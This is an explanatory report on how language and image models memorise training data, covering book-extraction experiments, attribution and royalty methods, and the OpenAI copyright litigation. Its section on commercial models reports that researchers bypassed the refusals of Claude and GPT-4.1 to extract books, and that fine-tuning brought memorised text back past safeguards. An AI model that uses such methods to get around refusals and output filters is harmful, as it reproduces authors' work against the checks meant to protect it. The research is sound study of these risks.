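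Two checks support the measure. No passage in Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published after the Llama models were trained, reached a probability of even one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. The researchers also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books. The only passages it reproduced from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* were famous quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible and a line from a Barack Obama speech, which it could have learned elsewhere. A short extracted passage is therefore good evidence that its words were in the training data, but not that the whole book was.

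The results depend on how much of the book the prompt supplies. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about an eighth of *Beloved* when given 50 tokens of context and nearly 80% when given 800. But it did not reproduce a long stretch of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, no matter how much of the preceding text the prompt included.

### A whole novel from a few words

High coverage on the 50-token test does not show that someone without a copy of the book could get it out of the model, because the test requires at least half of the book as prompts. To see whether the model could continue unaided, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and had it go on from its own output. They supplied no more of the text apart from chapter headings, which the software added. The model produced the entire 304-page book almost word for word, with a similarity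 score of 0.992 out of 1.

One of the few differences was in a line of Hagrid's. In the Books3 copy, he says he had better get a motorbike away, but in the model's output he is taking it back to Sirius, as in editions printed before 2004. Although Meta trained the model on Books3, that line must have come from another source, so even a complete extraction may not identify the copy that a developer used.

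The same procedure, started with the opening sentence of Coates's essay "The Case for Reparations", produced about 10,000 words, or the first two-thirds of the essay. It failed with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. The model wrote a different story, then started again from the opening paragraph. The researchers could identify none of Kadrey's prose in that story, but it named his hero and another of his characters.

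### Commercial models

Companies train their chatbots to refuse requests for long copyrighted passages, and some also filter the output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied only the beginning of each book, and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words in the right order. Their best runs recovered these shares of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

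| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the model comply at first? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | Yes |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | No |

The researchers could extract text from Claude and GPT-4.1 only after bypassing the models' refusals, and GPT-4.1 refused again at the end of the first chapter. They also extracted almost all of three more books from Claude, one under copyright and two out of copyright.

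These figures are close to a worst case. The researchers tried thirteen books, most of which they picked because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them, and they mainly reported the most successful run for each. Even so, most of the experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The settings differed between models, so readers cannot use the table to rank the companies. GPT-4.1 may have scored low because it had memorised less of the book or because its safeguards worked better.

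All four models are now more than a year old. The researchers told the companies about the results in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By then, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface, but the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

These experiments are useful to copyright owners because they do not require access to the training data. If a model reproduces thousands of words of a text in the right order, that is strong evidence that the developer used the text, even if the developer discloses nothing. The experiments also make it more plausible that Claude models retained some books in the way the judge in the Bartz case assumed, but they provide no evidence about *The Lost Night*.

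### Fine-tuning and the dispute over 90%

OpenAI and Google let customers fine-tune some of their models on the customers' own material. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that this can make models reproduce text from books they had memorised. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. After fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, the models reproduced text from books by more than 30 other authors. The longest unbroken passage was over 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had never reproduced more than 26 words in a row.

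Murakami's novels do not contain the other authors' prose, so the models must have learned those long passages earlier. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well. Liu and colleagues also tested two versions of Llama 3.1 405B that Meta released, one from before the training that turns it into a chatbot and one from after. The earlier version reproduced a lot of text and the chatbot very little, but fine-tuning the chatbot on Murakami brought most of the text back. This supports Cooper and Grimmelmann's view that a developer can block verbatim output while the text stays in the weights.

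The paper by Liu and colleagues became known for the bolder claim that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. A. Feder Cooper, who helped write the studies of Llama and the four commercial models, rejects that claim in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026). Cooper explains that the figure counts any match of five or more words, pooled over 100 outputs for every excerpt of a book. Many five-word phrases are predictable. The prompts were also summaries of the excerpts, so they supplied the names, the events and sometimes the author's own phrases. Liu and colleagues excluded five-word phrases that appeared in the prompt, but a model could still reassemble scattered words from a summary into text that matched the book.

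The paper's own data supports the objection. After fine-tuning on machine-written stories, GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, but its longest copied passage stayed at 18 words. Cooper criticises the paper for omitting the obvious control of running the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained. He does accept the long passages as genuine extraction.

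A later version of the paper gives the match lengths that Cooper had said were missing. In the tests on authors other than the one used for fine-tuning, average coverage was 48.5%. More than three-quarters of that came from matches of five to nine words. Only 5.6% of it, or roughly 3% of a book, came from matches of at least 50 words. The later version also adds controls that compare the tested books with unrelated books and outputs. These measure how many matches arise by chance, but not how many come from the summaries.

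A few books still stand out. GPT-4o's outputs reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 44% of *The Hunger Games* in matches of at least 50 words. But these matches are spread across many separate outputs, and putting them in order would require the book. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o tests alone cost at least $11,500, or about $140 a book. Anyone can buy *Coraline* for far less, so the experiment is better evidence that the model stores text than that it could replace the novel.

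Liu and colleagues also looked for the source of the recovered text. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words did not appear verbatim in two large collections of web text, but 80 of the 81 books were in Books3 or LibGen. This suggests the developers trained on complete books, perhaps pirated ones. The evidence is circumstantial, because an exact search misses web copies that differ slightly, and a book's presence in LibGen does not show that a company downloaded it from there.

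### Why models memorise some texts

Repetition is the best-established cause of memorization. A single appearance in the training data has little effect. In the OLMo experiment described earlier, one exposure reduced the average loss by 0.022 per token, which makes a 50-token passage about three times as likely. If the chance of producing the passage was one in a trillion before, it would rise to only about one in 330 billion. Hundreds of exposures can have a much larger effect.

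Famous books are easier to recover from models because pirates upload them in several editions, and fans and reviewers quote them. Models from Meta, Alibaba and Google all reproduced the same two parts of *Beloved*, and both parts contain quotations that are common online.

Larger models also memorise more. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the amount of extractable text rose consistently with a model's capacity and the repetition in its data. In the book study, Llama 3.1 reproduced 2.6% of the first *Harry Potter* novel with 8 billion weights and 96.3% with 70 billion. Size is not the only factor, since Qwen 2.5 72B reproduced about 6% of *The Alchemist* while the slightly smaller Llama 3.1 70B reproduced 49%.

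Llama 1 and Llama 2, at 65 and 70 billion weights, each reproduced a little over a third of the first *Harry Potter* book. Llama 3, also at 70 billion, reproduced 94%. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues do not know why, and doubt that duplicates in the training data are the whole reason. They rule out the idea that memorisation is simply a side effect of a better model, because Qwen 2.5 72B predicts text better on average and scores higher on benchmarks, but memorised less.

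Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates before training. This is easy for identical files but much harder for two editions of a novel, or for a chapter that fans have quoted in pieces on a hundred websites. Removing duplicates still leaves one copy of each text in the training data, so the developer has still used the book even though there is weaker evidence of it.

### What each side can use in court

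Cooper, Lemley and colleagues think their results complicate both sides' arguments. Book authors can use the results to argue that some models contain copies of some books. If a court agreed and rejected fair use, a company that publishes such a model could owe statutory damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work. The court could also order infringing copies destroyed.

AI companies can point to the books that the models barely reproduced, including most of those by the authors who sued Meta. They can also argue that a person who needs thousands of prompts to get an infringing passage shares the blame. That argument is weaker for the first *Harry Potter* book, because extracting it took a prompt of a few words and standard software.

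The results also make it harder for authors to sue as a group. In a class action, the plaintiffs have to show that the members' claims raise common questions, but a model may memorise one book and not another. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced 14% of Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, under 1% of his novel *The Water Dancer* and none of *The Beautiful Struggle*. Mark Lemley, one of the paper's authors, has represented AI companies in copyright cases, as the paper discloses, but the data supports the point. This variation between books is much less of an obstacle to claims about downloading, since a developer that downloads a pirated library copies every book in it.

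The study also weakens the comparison with Google Books. Google kept its scans in an internal database, and a court dismissed the risk that hackers would get at them. People who download a model's weights already have whatever text those weights contain. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues doubt that many readers would extract a book this way, since there are easier ways to pirate one. They also see no good reason for the law to be harsher on companies that publish their weights than on those that keep similar models private. Sag cites the study in his brief when he argues that courts should judge a model by its outputs under realistic conditions. These experiments were not designed to measure how often ordinary users receive copied text.

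### From some books to all, and from most to none

Extraction results do not support the claim, made by some critics of AI, that a model is a copy of everything it trained on. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. Llama's memorisation of *Harry Potter* therefore does not prove that the model contains another author's book from Books3.

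A model may have memorised parts of a book even if a test recovered nothing from it. The usual test counts only exact wording and typically uses a short prompt. In the study of 200 books, each token also had to be among the model's 40 most likely choices, so one token outside that group could reduce a passage's probability to zero even if the model had memorised the rest.

A model can memorise a passage so weakly that no user could ever make enough attempts to get it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with similar books outside it, and found that a 50-token passage could show signs of memorisation at probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁷, or an average of about 29% per token. Such a passage counts as memorised because the model predicts it better than it would predict comparable text it had not seen. The researchers call memorised text "extractable" only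 if a realistic number of attempts would almost certainly produce it.

A failed attempt to extract a book from a model is useful evidence about the risk that the model will output the book, especially if many attempts with long prompts have failed. It is weak evidence about what the weights store, and weaker still about whether the developer used the book. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, was trained on *Sandman Slim* but reproduced almost none of it.

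## Methods for tracing an output back to its sources

An author who wants credit usually has to trace a paragraph, picture or song that a model produced back to the people whose work went into it. Extraction experiments work in the other direction, starting from a known book and looking for it in a model. Some tracing methods search the training data for items that resemble the output. Others estimate which items caused it, meaning that the output would have been different without them. The two approaches can give different answers, because a web page may contain the same sentence as an output without having affected it, and a novel may have shaped a paragraph that shares none of its wording.

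### Searching for matching text

Anyone can search the Allen Institute's public OLMo training data for the wording of a model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this in seconds. For one of the models, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

Reading through all of that for every answer would take far too long, so the institute built an index in advance. The index, called a suffix array, lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. All the places where "going on an adventure" occurs are therefore next to each other, like words with the same opening letters in a dictionary. A search that halves the remaining list at each step finds them in about 42 steps.

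For each token in the answer, the tool looks up the text from that token onward in a sorted list of the training text. If the training data does not contain all of that text, the search ends where it would have belonged in the list. One of the two neighbouring entries must contain the longest match, so a single lookup finds it. The tool then drops any match that lies inside a longer one and keeps roughly one match for every 20 tokens, preferring long phrases with unusual words. The search takes 4.46 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens.

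The user sees the matching phrases highlighted in the answer, next to a panel of training documents that contain them. The panel lists up to ten documents for each phrase, with the most relevant first. For most web pages, the user can open the document and find the original address.

In one demonstration, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien. The tracing tool highlighted the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" and matched it to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. But Bilbo says the line in Peter Jackson's first *Hobbit* film, so a reader who took the match as a credit would credit the fan instead of the screenwriters. OLMo could have learned the phrase from any page that quotes it, or produced it without having seen it, since the words are so ordinary. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer, or even as citations for it.

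Text matching also misses sources whose wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test in which researchers renamed the variables and functions in code. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method at ranking the true source. Each new name broke a long match into short fragments that many other programs also contained. A coding assistant could therefore reuse someone's routine with different variable names, and the original code would rank lower in the results.

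Still, a developer could restore some credit by searching its training data this way. The institute runs its search on one server with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of disk space, a trivial expense for a large AI company. The search works for any model whose provider has the full training data. Developers that keep their data secret have reasons other than the cost of searching it.

### Training again without the work

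To find out whether a novel caused an output, a developer could train a second model on the same data without the novel and compare the two. With a chatbot, the developer could check whether the second model gives the original answer a lower probability. With an image generator, the developer could start both models from the same random noise and compare the pictures.

Nobody can retrain a model once for every item in a large training set, leaving out a different item each time. For the OLMo model, that would take 3.2 billion more training runs. One run per item may not be enough either, because training involves random choices that can hide a small effect. *LoRIF* (2026) describes an experiment that tested the removal of just 50 training items from GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards. The researchers trained 50 complete versions with different random choices, and for each of those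 trained 50 more, each missing one of the 50 items, for a total of 2,550 runs.

Removing a publisher's whole list, or everything by one artist, would require fewer training runs. But even that usually takes too much computation, according to *GUDA*, which proposes a way to estimate the effect of removing a group of images without retraining from scratch.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates what retraining would show, using only the finished model and its training data. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

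I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training item, q is the output and L is the model's loss. The gradient ∇L(z) lists, for each weight, how fast the loss on z would rise if that weight increased slightly. ∇L(q) is the same list for q. The Hessian, H, measures how the gradient changes as the weights change, averaged over all the training data, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The raised T means that, after H⁻¹ adjusts one of the two lists, the formula multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results.

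If a model had only one weight, the formula would be the product of the two slopes divided by the curvature. The score is large when the training item and the output pull the weight strongly in the same direction and the rest of the data barely constrains it. With n training items, removing z should raise the loss on the output by about I/n. A positive score therefore means the item helped make the output more likely.

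The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. Researchers therefore compress the gradients and approximate the Hessian. The crudest method leaves out the Hessian entirely, while a more careful one, K-FAC, estimates it for each layer of the model from smaller matrices.

The theory is also less reliable for neural networks than the formula suggests, because it assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, and developers normally stop before that. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore treats influence scores as showing how a model would respond if an item counted for slightly more, not as direct predictions of what would happen without it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched the effects of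 real changes to a language model's data.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores at least point to relevant text. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then removed every sentence they could find that used a certain grammatical construction or linked the two names in a certain fact, and retrained them. They kept the questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the removed sentences had presumably made the difference. A good influence method should rank those sentences near the top.

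The results depended heavily on the subject. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring items came from the removed set. The best result was 35% for facts and 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", although an ordinary keyword search got every one of the pronouns right. The setting was favourable because the researchers could compare each correct sentence with an incorrect version, which somebody tracing a chatbot's answer usually can't do.

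Many of the other high-scoring items were related to the question in some way. When Sindlinger and colleagues traced facts such as Paris being the capital of France, about two-thirds of the top-scoring Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one of the two names. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Such sentences may have helped the model, but few people would accept them as the source of the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors in these scores could lead to "unfair compensation".

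A more exact method, introduced in *MAGIC* (2025), works backwards through every step of training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that it predicts the effect of changing the data almost perfectly. But *MAGIC* explains that the method requires a pass forwards and backwards through the whole training process for each output. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that over thousands of pretraining steps, the numbers it computes become too large for the computer to represent.

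In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues at Sony AI (2026) tested several methods for image generators by retraining the model. They generated 20 images at a time and had each method pick the most influential 2% of the training data for each image. They then removed all the picks, retrained the model and generated the images again from the same noise. The table shows how likely an image was to change more after this removal than after the removal of random training images. A score of 0.5 means the method was no better than random selection.

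| Method | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ArtBench (paintings) | COCO (captioned photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual similarity (CLIP) | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.716 |
| Best earlier influence method | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.715 |
| An earlier "unlearning" method | 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.531 |
| Sony AI's method | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 |

Sony AI's method makes a copy of the model forget the generated image, then looks for training images that the copy now handles worse. It had the best average results on each of the three datasets, but its lead was smallest on COCO, the most complex. The researchers describe earlier methods as too unreliable for real use. They also found that when they deleted up to 40% of the training data at random and retrained the model, it generated images strikingly similar to those it had generated before.

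### Images that no single work explains

Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT found a way to run the removal test exactly, without retraining the model each time. Their paper *Outputs of Generative Diffusion Models Are Often Unattributable* (Nature Communications, August 2026) covers diffusion models, image generators that turn random noise into a picture step by step.

MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes image generators that are each built as an ensemble of smaller models, with each model trained on a different part of the data. Switching off the smaller models trained on a particular picture shows what the generator would have drawn without it. The ensembles did poorly with little training data, but overall their images were about as good by standard measures as those of 24 ordinary models trained on the same data.

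Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections. For each generated image, they removed one training item at a time and recorded the largest change any removal caused, which they call the counterfactual radius. This radius shrank as the training set grew, following a power law, so each doubling of the data reduced it by about the same proportion. They call this trend "attribution decay".

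The decay persisted when the researchers kept the removed share constant, so it does not occur only because a single picture is a smaller share of a larger collection. It also appeared in models that follow text prompts, and when the researchers trained 1,282 separate small models instead of switching off parts of an ensemble. They trained separate models because an ensemble might dilute each picture's effect more than an ordinary model does. But they could run this check only on a small scale, so it does not rule out some dilution in the larger ensembles.

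For some ensembles, researchers removed every picture of a given person or every work by a given artist. Paul Melcher, who has long worked in image licensing, describes two examples in Kaptur. Removing everything by the fifteenth-century painter Robert Campin from a model trained on 1,336 artworks substantially changed a generated image, but removing everything by Thomas Jones from a model trained on 50,000 artworks left the image essentially unchanged.

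Melcher also reports that Dai and Gifford tested the common-sense method of looking for the training image that most resembles the output. With tens of thousands of training images, the closest match was almost never the cause. This partly repeats the earlier finding, because at that scale an output rarely has a single cause for any method to find.

"Unattributable" here means that removing any one picture, person or artist would leave the output much the same. It does not mean that the model made the image from nothing, or that image generators never copy. Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* overstates this by saying that even an output that looks exactly like an artist's work would stay the same without that work. Melcher points out that commercial generators still produce near-copies of training images about once in a million outputs, and that a recognisable copy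 of a painting must draw on information about that painting. Removing one file does not remove the work from the training data if posters, parodies and other people's photographs of it remain.

The study's largest training set was also thousands of times smaller than those of commercial generators, so applying the result to commercial generators is an extrapolation. The trend suggests that individual works matter even less at that scale.

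### Which side the result supports

This work strongly supports the critics' claim that source and credit disappear, at least for images. In most cases no later investigation could identify a single picture behind an output, because the output does not depend on any single picture. Training on more images makes this worse. "The more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is," Dai told Yavuz (2026) in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*.

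Developers can use the same result to argue that no individual artist is owed anything for an image that would have existed without her. Gifford leans this way, telling MIT that these models "are creative" and do not simply copy. The argument works against an illustrator who claims that a particular picture came from her portfolio, but it fails as a defence of the whole enterprise, because many causes can matter together when none of them matters alone. Voters elect the winner of a landslide even though no single vote decides it. Dai accepts the equivalent point about art, and told Yavuz that the model would not exist if every artwork were removed from the training data.

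The same problem affects payment. Suppose that either of two similar photographs alone could teach a model to draw a certain bridge, and that this ability is worth $100. Removing one photograph changes nothing, so the removal test would pay both photographers nothing. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each photograph's contribution over the orders in which the photographs could have been added. Whichever is added first contributes the full $100, so each photographer gets $50. Calculating this for a real model is even harder than testing removals one at a time, and *Content ARCs* (2025), a proposal for licensing creative work, says that such methods do not scale to billions of items.

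Removing larger groups of works could settle some of the disagreement. Sony AI's experiment already shows that influence can be traced to a group of works even when no single work matters. On CIFAR-10, removing the 1,000 training pictures (2% of the data) judged most influential for each image usually changed it more than random deletion did. If a few hundred fantasy painters turned out to account for most of a generator's ability to depict dragons, they would have a much stronger claim as a group than any of them has alone. Researchers would need to remove copies and imitations along with the originals.

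For language models, the question is still open. Dai and Gifford suspect that redundancy causes the decay, because the same features occur in many training items. Text is often redundant too. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that linked the two names in each fact their Wikipedia model had learned. The retrained model still got most of those facts right, although the filter may have missed some sentences. A particular plot twist or turn of phrase is presumably repeated less often than a fact such as the name of a country's capital. If Dai and Gifford are right, removing duplicates to reduce memorisation could also make outputs easier to trace.

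If people's works affect a model's output only as a group, whether the company owes them something depends on whether one sees a large collection of art as many separate works or as something its makers produced together. Experiments that remove works from the training data can't settle that question.

Dai and Gifford also suggest a use for their method that should worry artists. According to Melcher, the paper describes generating images repeatedly and keeping only those with a small counterfactual radius, which a company could then offer as evidence that an image does not derive from the plaintiff's work. The paper presents this as a way to deny that the company had access to the work, which a plaintiff normally has to show. That argument looks weak if the company's own records show that it trained on the work, because it then had access regardless of what a different model would have generated.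 Gifford told MIT that companies need to adopt such methods if they want to claim that their outputs do not derive from individual people's work.

### Royalties by estimated influence

In music, collecting societies have begun to base payments on influence scores anyway. STIM, which represents Swedish songwriters and publishers, launched a licence for AI companies in September 2025. The Stockholm start-up Songfox was the first to sign up, and the company Sureel does the tracing. STIM's Simon Gozzi told Euronews (2025) that AI firms would pay licence fees and a share of revenue, with some money up front for training. ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026) reports that the Canadian society SOCAN announced a similar partnership with the start-up Musical AI in July 2026. Under that plan, musicians choose whether to take part, and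 receive credit and payment when their work measurably influences a generated track.

The best evidence on whether such scores are accurate enough comes from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*. They fine-tuned an existing music generator, Stable Audio Open, on the catalogues of 22 artists, then repeated the training 22 times, leaving out a different artist each time. They took the difference each omission made to 200 generated tracks as the measure of that artist's true contribution, and compared it with the scores from two influence methods that need no retraining.

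To decide how accurate is accurate enough, they compared a royalty with a fixed fee. Most musicians prefer a steady income to an unpredictable one of the same average size, so a royalty is worth the risk only if it follows their real contribution fairly closely. Zhang and colleagues express this as

royalty rate = informativeness / risk aversion

with the rate limited to between 0 and 1. Informativeness is the slope of an artist's true contribution against the measured score. It is 1 for a perfect score and 0 for one that carries no information. At most one of the 22 artists had scores precise enough for a royalty to beat a fixed fee. Some scores ran in the wrong direction. Under one method, six artists would have tended to earn more from the tracks they had influenced less.

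The two methods ranked contributions about equally well, but their scores differed in size by a factor of roughly 1,000. A society that divides a fixed pot of money could correct for this if the factor were the same for everyone, but errors in direction would be harder to correct. In a second experiment, with 100 artists and a model that writes melodies and harmonies instead of audio, no artist had scores that were good enough. The researchers estimate that the signal-to-noise ratio would have to improve 25 to 40 times to close half of the gap between current methods and perfect attribution.

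The experiment may somewhat understate the methods' accuracy, because leaving out each catalogue only once gives a noisy measure of its true contribution. But it also gave them an easier task than they would face in practice, since each of the 22 artists supplied a sizeable share of the extra training data, whereas a commercial model may learn from millions of songs. If attribution decays in music as it does in images, a typical songwriter's influence on a given track would be too small to measure.

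It is also unclear what kind of influence a royalty should reward. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026) points out that a score can mix a song's effect on one track with its effect on everything the model produces. A drummer whose recordings taught the model to keep time would have the second kind of influence. A royalty for that influence would in effect be a flat fee for being in the training data.

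Promoters of these schemes have claimed more than this evidence supports. CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, says in *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence* that Sureel can trace each output to the human works that influenced it. STIM is more careful on its own website, calling attribution "a relatively new and untested method". It plans to divide the money from generated music by influence scores only where they are reliable, and otherwise by how the service used the works in training.

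Songwriters will find the scores hard to check. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025) note in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* that existing methods for diffusion models, which generate images and audio, typically require access to the model's gradients or retraining. Outsiders can't get at the gradients of a proprietary model or retrain it. Whoever runs the tracing also needs to be independent. STIM's licence requires "neutral, third-party attribution technology", Music Business Worldwide reported when the licence launched. In June 2026, Warner agreed to buy Sureel, STIM's preferred provider, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI*. Warner says Sureel will keep operating as a separate platform, but Warner would own the company that measures how much influence Warner's songs have compared with everyone else's.

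STIM avoids these difficulties by splitting AI companies' payments for training equally among all the works in the licence. This requires only a list of the works, such as the catalogue Anthropic made of the books it scanned. A forgotten album track earns as much as a hit, but nobody has to work out which of them an AI system drew on.

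## Evidence from AI systems in use

Extraction experiments show what a determined researcher can get out of a model, but they don't measure how often ordinary users receive copied text. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from the New York litigation against OpenAI, where experts for both sides searched millions of real conversations.

### Twenty-four copies in 20 million chats

The New York Times and four other groups of news publishers are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles. In OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on 4 September, the company reports that its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' work and found 24 instances of "verbatim regurgitation". It used the figure again on 23 October, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The rate is

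24 / 20,000,000 = 0.00012%

or 1.2 per million chats. If the sample was random, chance alone leaves a margin of roughly 0.8 to 1.8 per million.

The publishers' experts and the authors suing OpenAI over their books each made their own counts. The table converts all the results to copies per million chats, using OpenAI's account of the rival counts.

| Counted by | Works | Copies per million chats |
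|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | News articles | 1.2 |
| The Times and the Daily News group | News articles | 1.1 |
| Ziff Davis | News articles | 0.2 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | News articles | 0.08 |
| The Intercept | News articles | 0.02 |
| OpenAI | 212 books | 0.7 |
| The authors | Books | 0.3 |

The experts did not all search the same conversations. The Intercept's rate is less than one copy in 20 million conversations, so its expert must have searched a larger set. OpenAI mentions a total of 108 million, which matches the 20 million plus two internal collections, of 78 million and 10 million, that the publishers learned about during the case.

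OpenAI does not say how long a match had to be to enter its count of 24. In a companion brief on books, OpenAI (2026) describes regurgitation as a model continuing a memorised passage word for word when given its start. For books, it also counted "near-verbatim" text. Twelve of the 14 copies from books were 32 words or shorter, and the other two were 67 and 122 words. In the news searches, the longest copies were 29 and 43 words.

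OpenAI reports that no copy amounted to more than 0.017% of a book. That figure looks wrong, because a 122-word passage would be that small a share only in a book of over 700,000 words. The correct figure may be 0.17%.

The missing threshold matters because a search for 15-word matches will find more than a search for 50-word matches. The publishers were more explicit about copies in the training data. *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, from PPC Land, reports that the Times and the Daily News group seek judgment only on articles where 80% of the three-word sequences appear in OpenAI's copy and the two texts share 16 consecutive words. A similar rule for the chats would let outsiders interpret the figure of 24.

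Any count of verbatim text also leaves out close paraphrase, which the publishers complain about too. The Authors Guild (2026) and its fellow plaintiffs say in their own brief that OpenAI's models reproduce their books to users, but the evidence is redacted in the public version.

### Why the rate is so low

People seldom ask ChatGPT for old newspaper articles. More than 95% of the Times articles in the case appeared before November 2015, and two-thirds before 1981. A chat about a recipe or a spreadsheet counts towards the 20 million even though a newspaper quotation would be irrelevant to it. The rate therefore depends on what users ask for as well as on what the model does.

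It would be more useful to know how often ChatGPT copies an article when someone asks about it. OpenAI's expert came closer to measuring this with prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles, which produced over 68,000 outputs and no copies. The test shows that copying is uncommon even when the prompt is about the article, but it can't rule out a rate many times higher than the one in the chat logs. A model that copied text in 44 of every million answers would still have about a 5% chance of producing no copies in 68,000.

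OpenAI also works to prevent copying by removing duplicates from its training data, training its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and filtering outputs as the model writes them. Comparing each output with trillions of words of training data would be too slow, so the filter uses a compact index of passages that the models were especially likely to reproduce in OpenAI's tests. The index is a Bloom filter, a data structure that can quickly rule out passages that aren't in the index but occasionally flags one by mistake.

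The low rate is therefore evidence about a finished product with its safeguards on, not about what the weights contain. The authors' expert prompted the models with passages from the books and got one model to produce 1,899 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones*.

The filter also makes it risky to apply the rate to other people's work. In a July 2026 motion, the publishers say that OpenAI searched its training data for Times articles and kept a list of those its models were likely to reproduce (News Plaintiffs, 2026). If the filter protects the Times especially well, the models may copy more often from a small magazine that has never threatened to sue. Nobody has published a count for such a magazine.

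### How the sample was drawn

The publishers first asked for 120 million chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, arguing that a smaller sample would be easier to strip of personal details and still large enough for statistics. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that the publishers accepted, but that OpenAI then proposed to hand over only chats that matched keyword searches. Nobody could have calculated a rate from those chats alone. A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample.

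The publishers' July motion asks the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. They say OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the chats they had selected. It had deleted more than a million of them, and it replaced another 731,402 after what it called a processing error. The publishers argue that the replacements left too few chats in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages, when it would have had access to their latest articles. They also say OpenAI deleted billions of other chats after they sued. OpenAI had objected to keeping and producing the logs, citing cost and its users' privacy.

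The replacements probably matter less than the publishers suggest. If the two million missing chats contained copies at ten times the rate of the rest, they would have held 24 copies, and the overall rate would rise from 1.2 to about 2.3 per million. For the overall rate to reach one copy in 10,000 chats, about one in every thousand missing chats would have to contain a copy.

The redactions could be a bigger problem. OpenAI first delivered the sample with 19 billion pieces of text blacked out, and the magistrate judge called that version "unusable". A second version in January 2026 had fewer redactions, but the publishers say it still hid some of their names and web addresses. An exact search can miss a copied sentence if a name in the middle is blacked out. News articles are full of names, so the redactions could lower the count considerably. OpenAI could measure the effect by running the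 same search on the unredacted chats.

The sample also covers only the consumer version of ChatGPT, not business accounts or apps that other companies build on OpenAI's models. The publishers say OpenAI destroyed nearly all its logs from the service that such apps use.

According to a court letter from OpenAI (2025), the publishers' expert expected, before anyone had counted, that 0.001% to 0.006% of the outputs would contain relevant material, or 10 to 60 per million. That is well above what any expert later found. "Relevant" may have included summaries and answers based on retrieved articles, so the expected and later rates are not directly comparable. Still, the experts did not find widespread copying of articles in the logs.

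### From a rate to a number of copies

A tiny rate can still produce many copies. OpenAI says that over a billion people use its models. If each of them had one chat a day, the expected number of copies would be

1,000,000,000 × 0.0000012 = 1,200 a day

or about 438,000 a year. At one chat a week it would be about 62,000 a year. The number of chats per person is a guess, but the publishers say that OpenAI has stored tens of billions of chats in compressed form since the Times sued. At the same rate, every ten billion chats would contain 12,000 copies.

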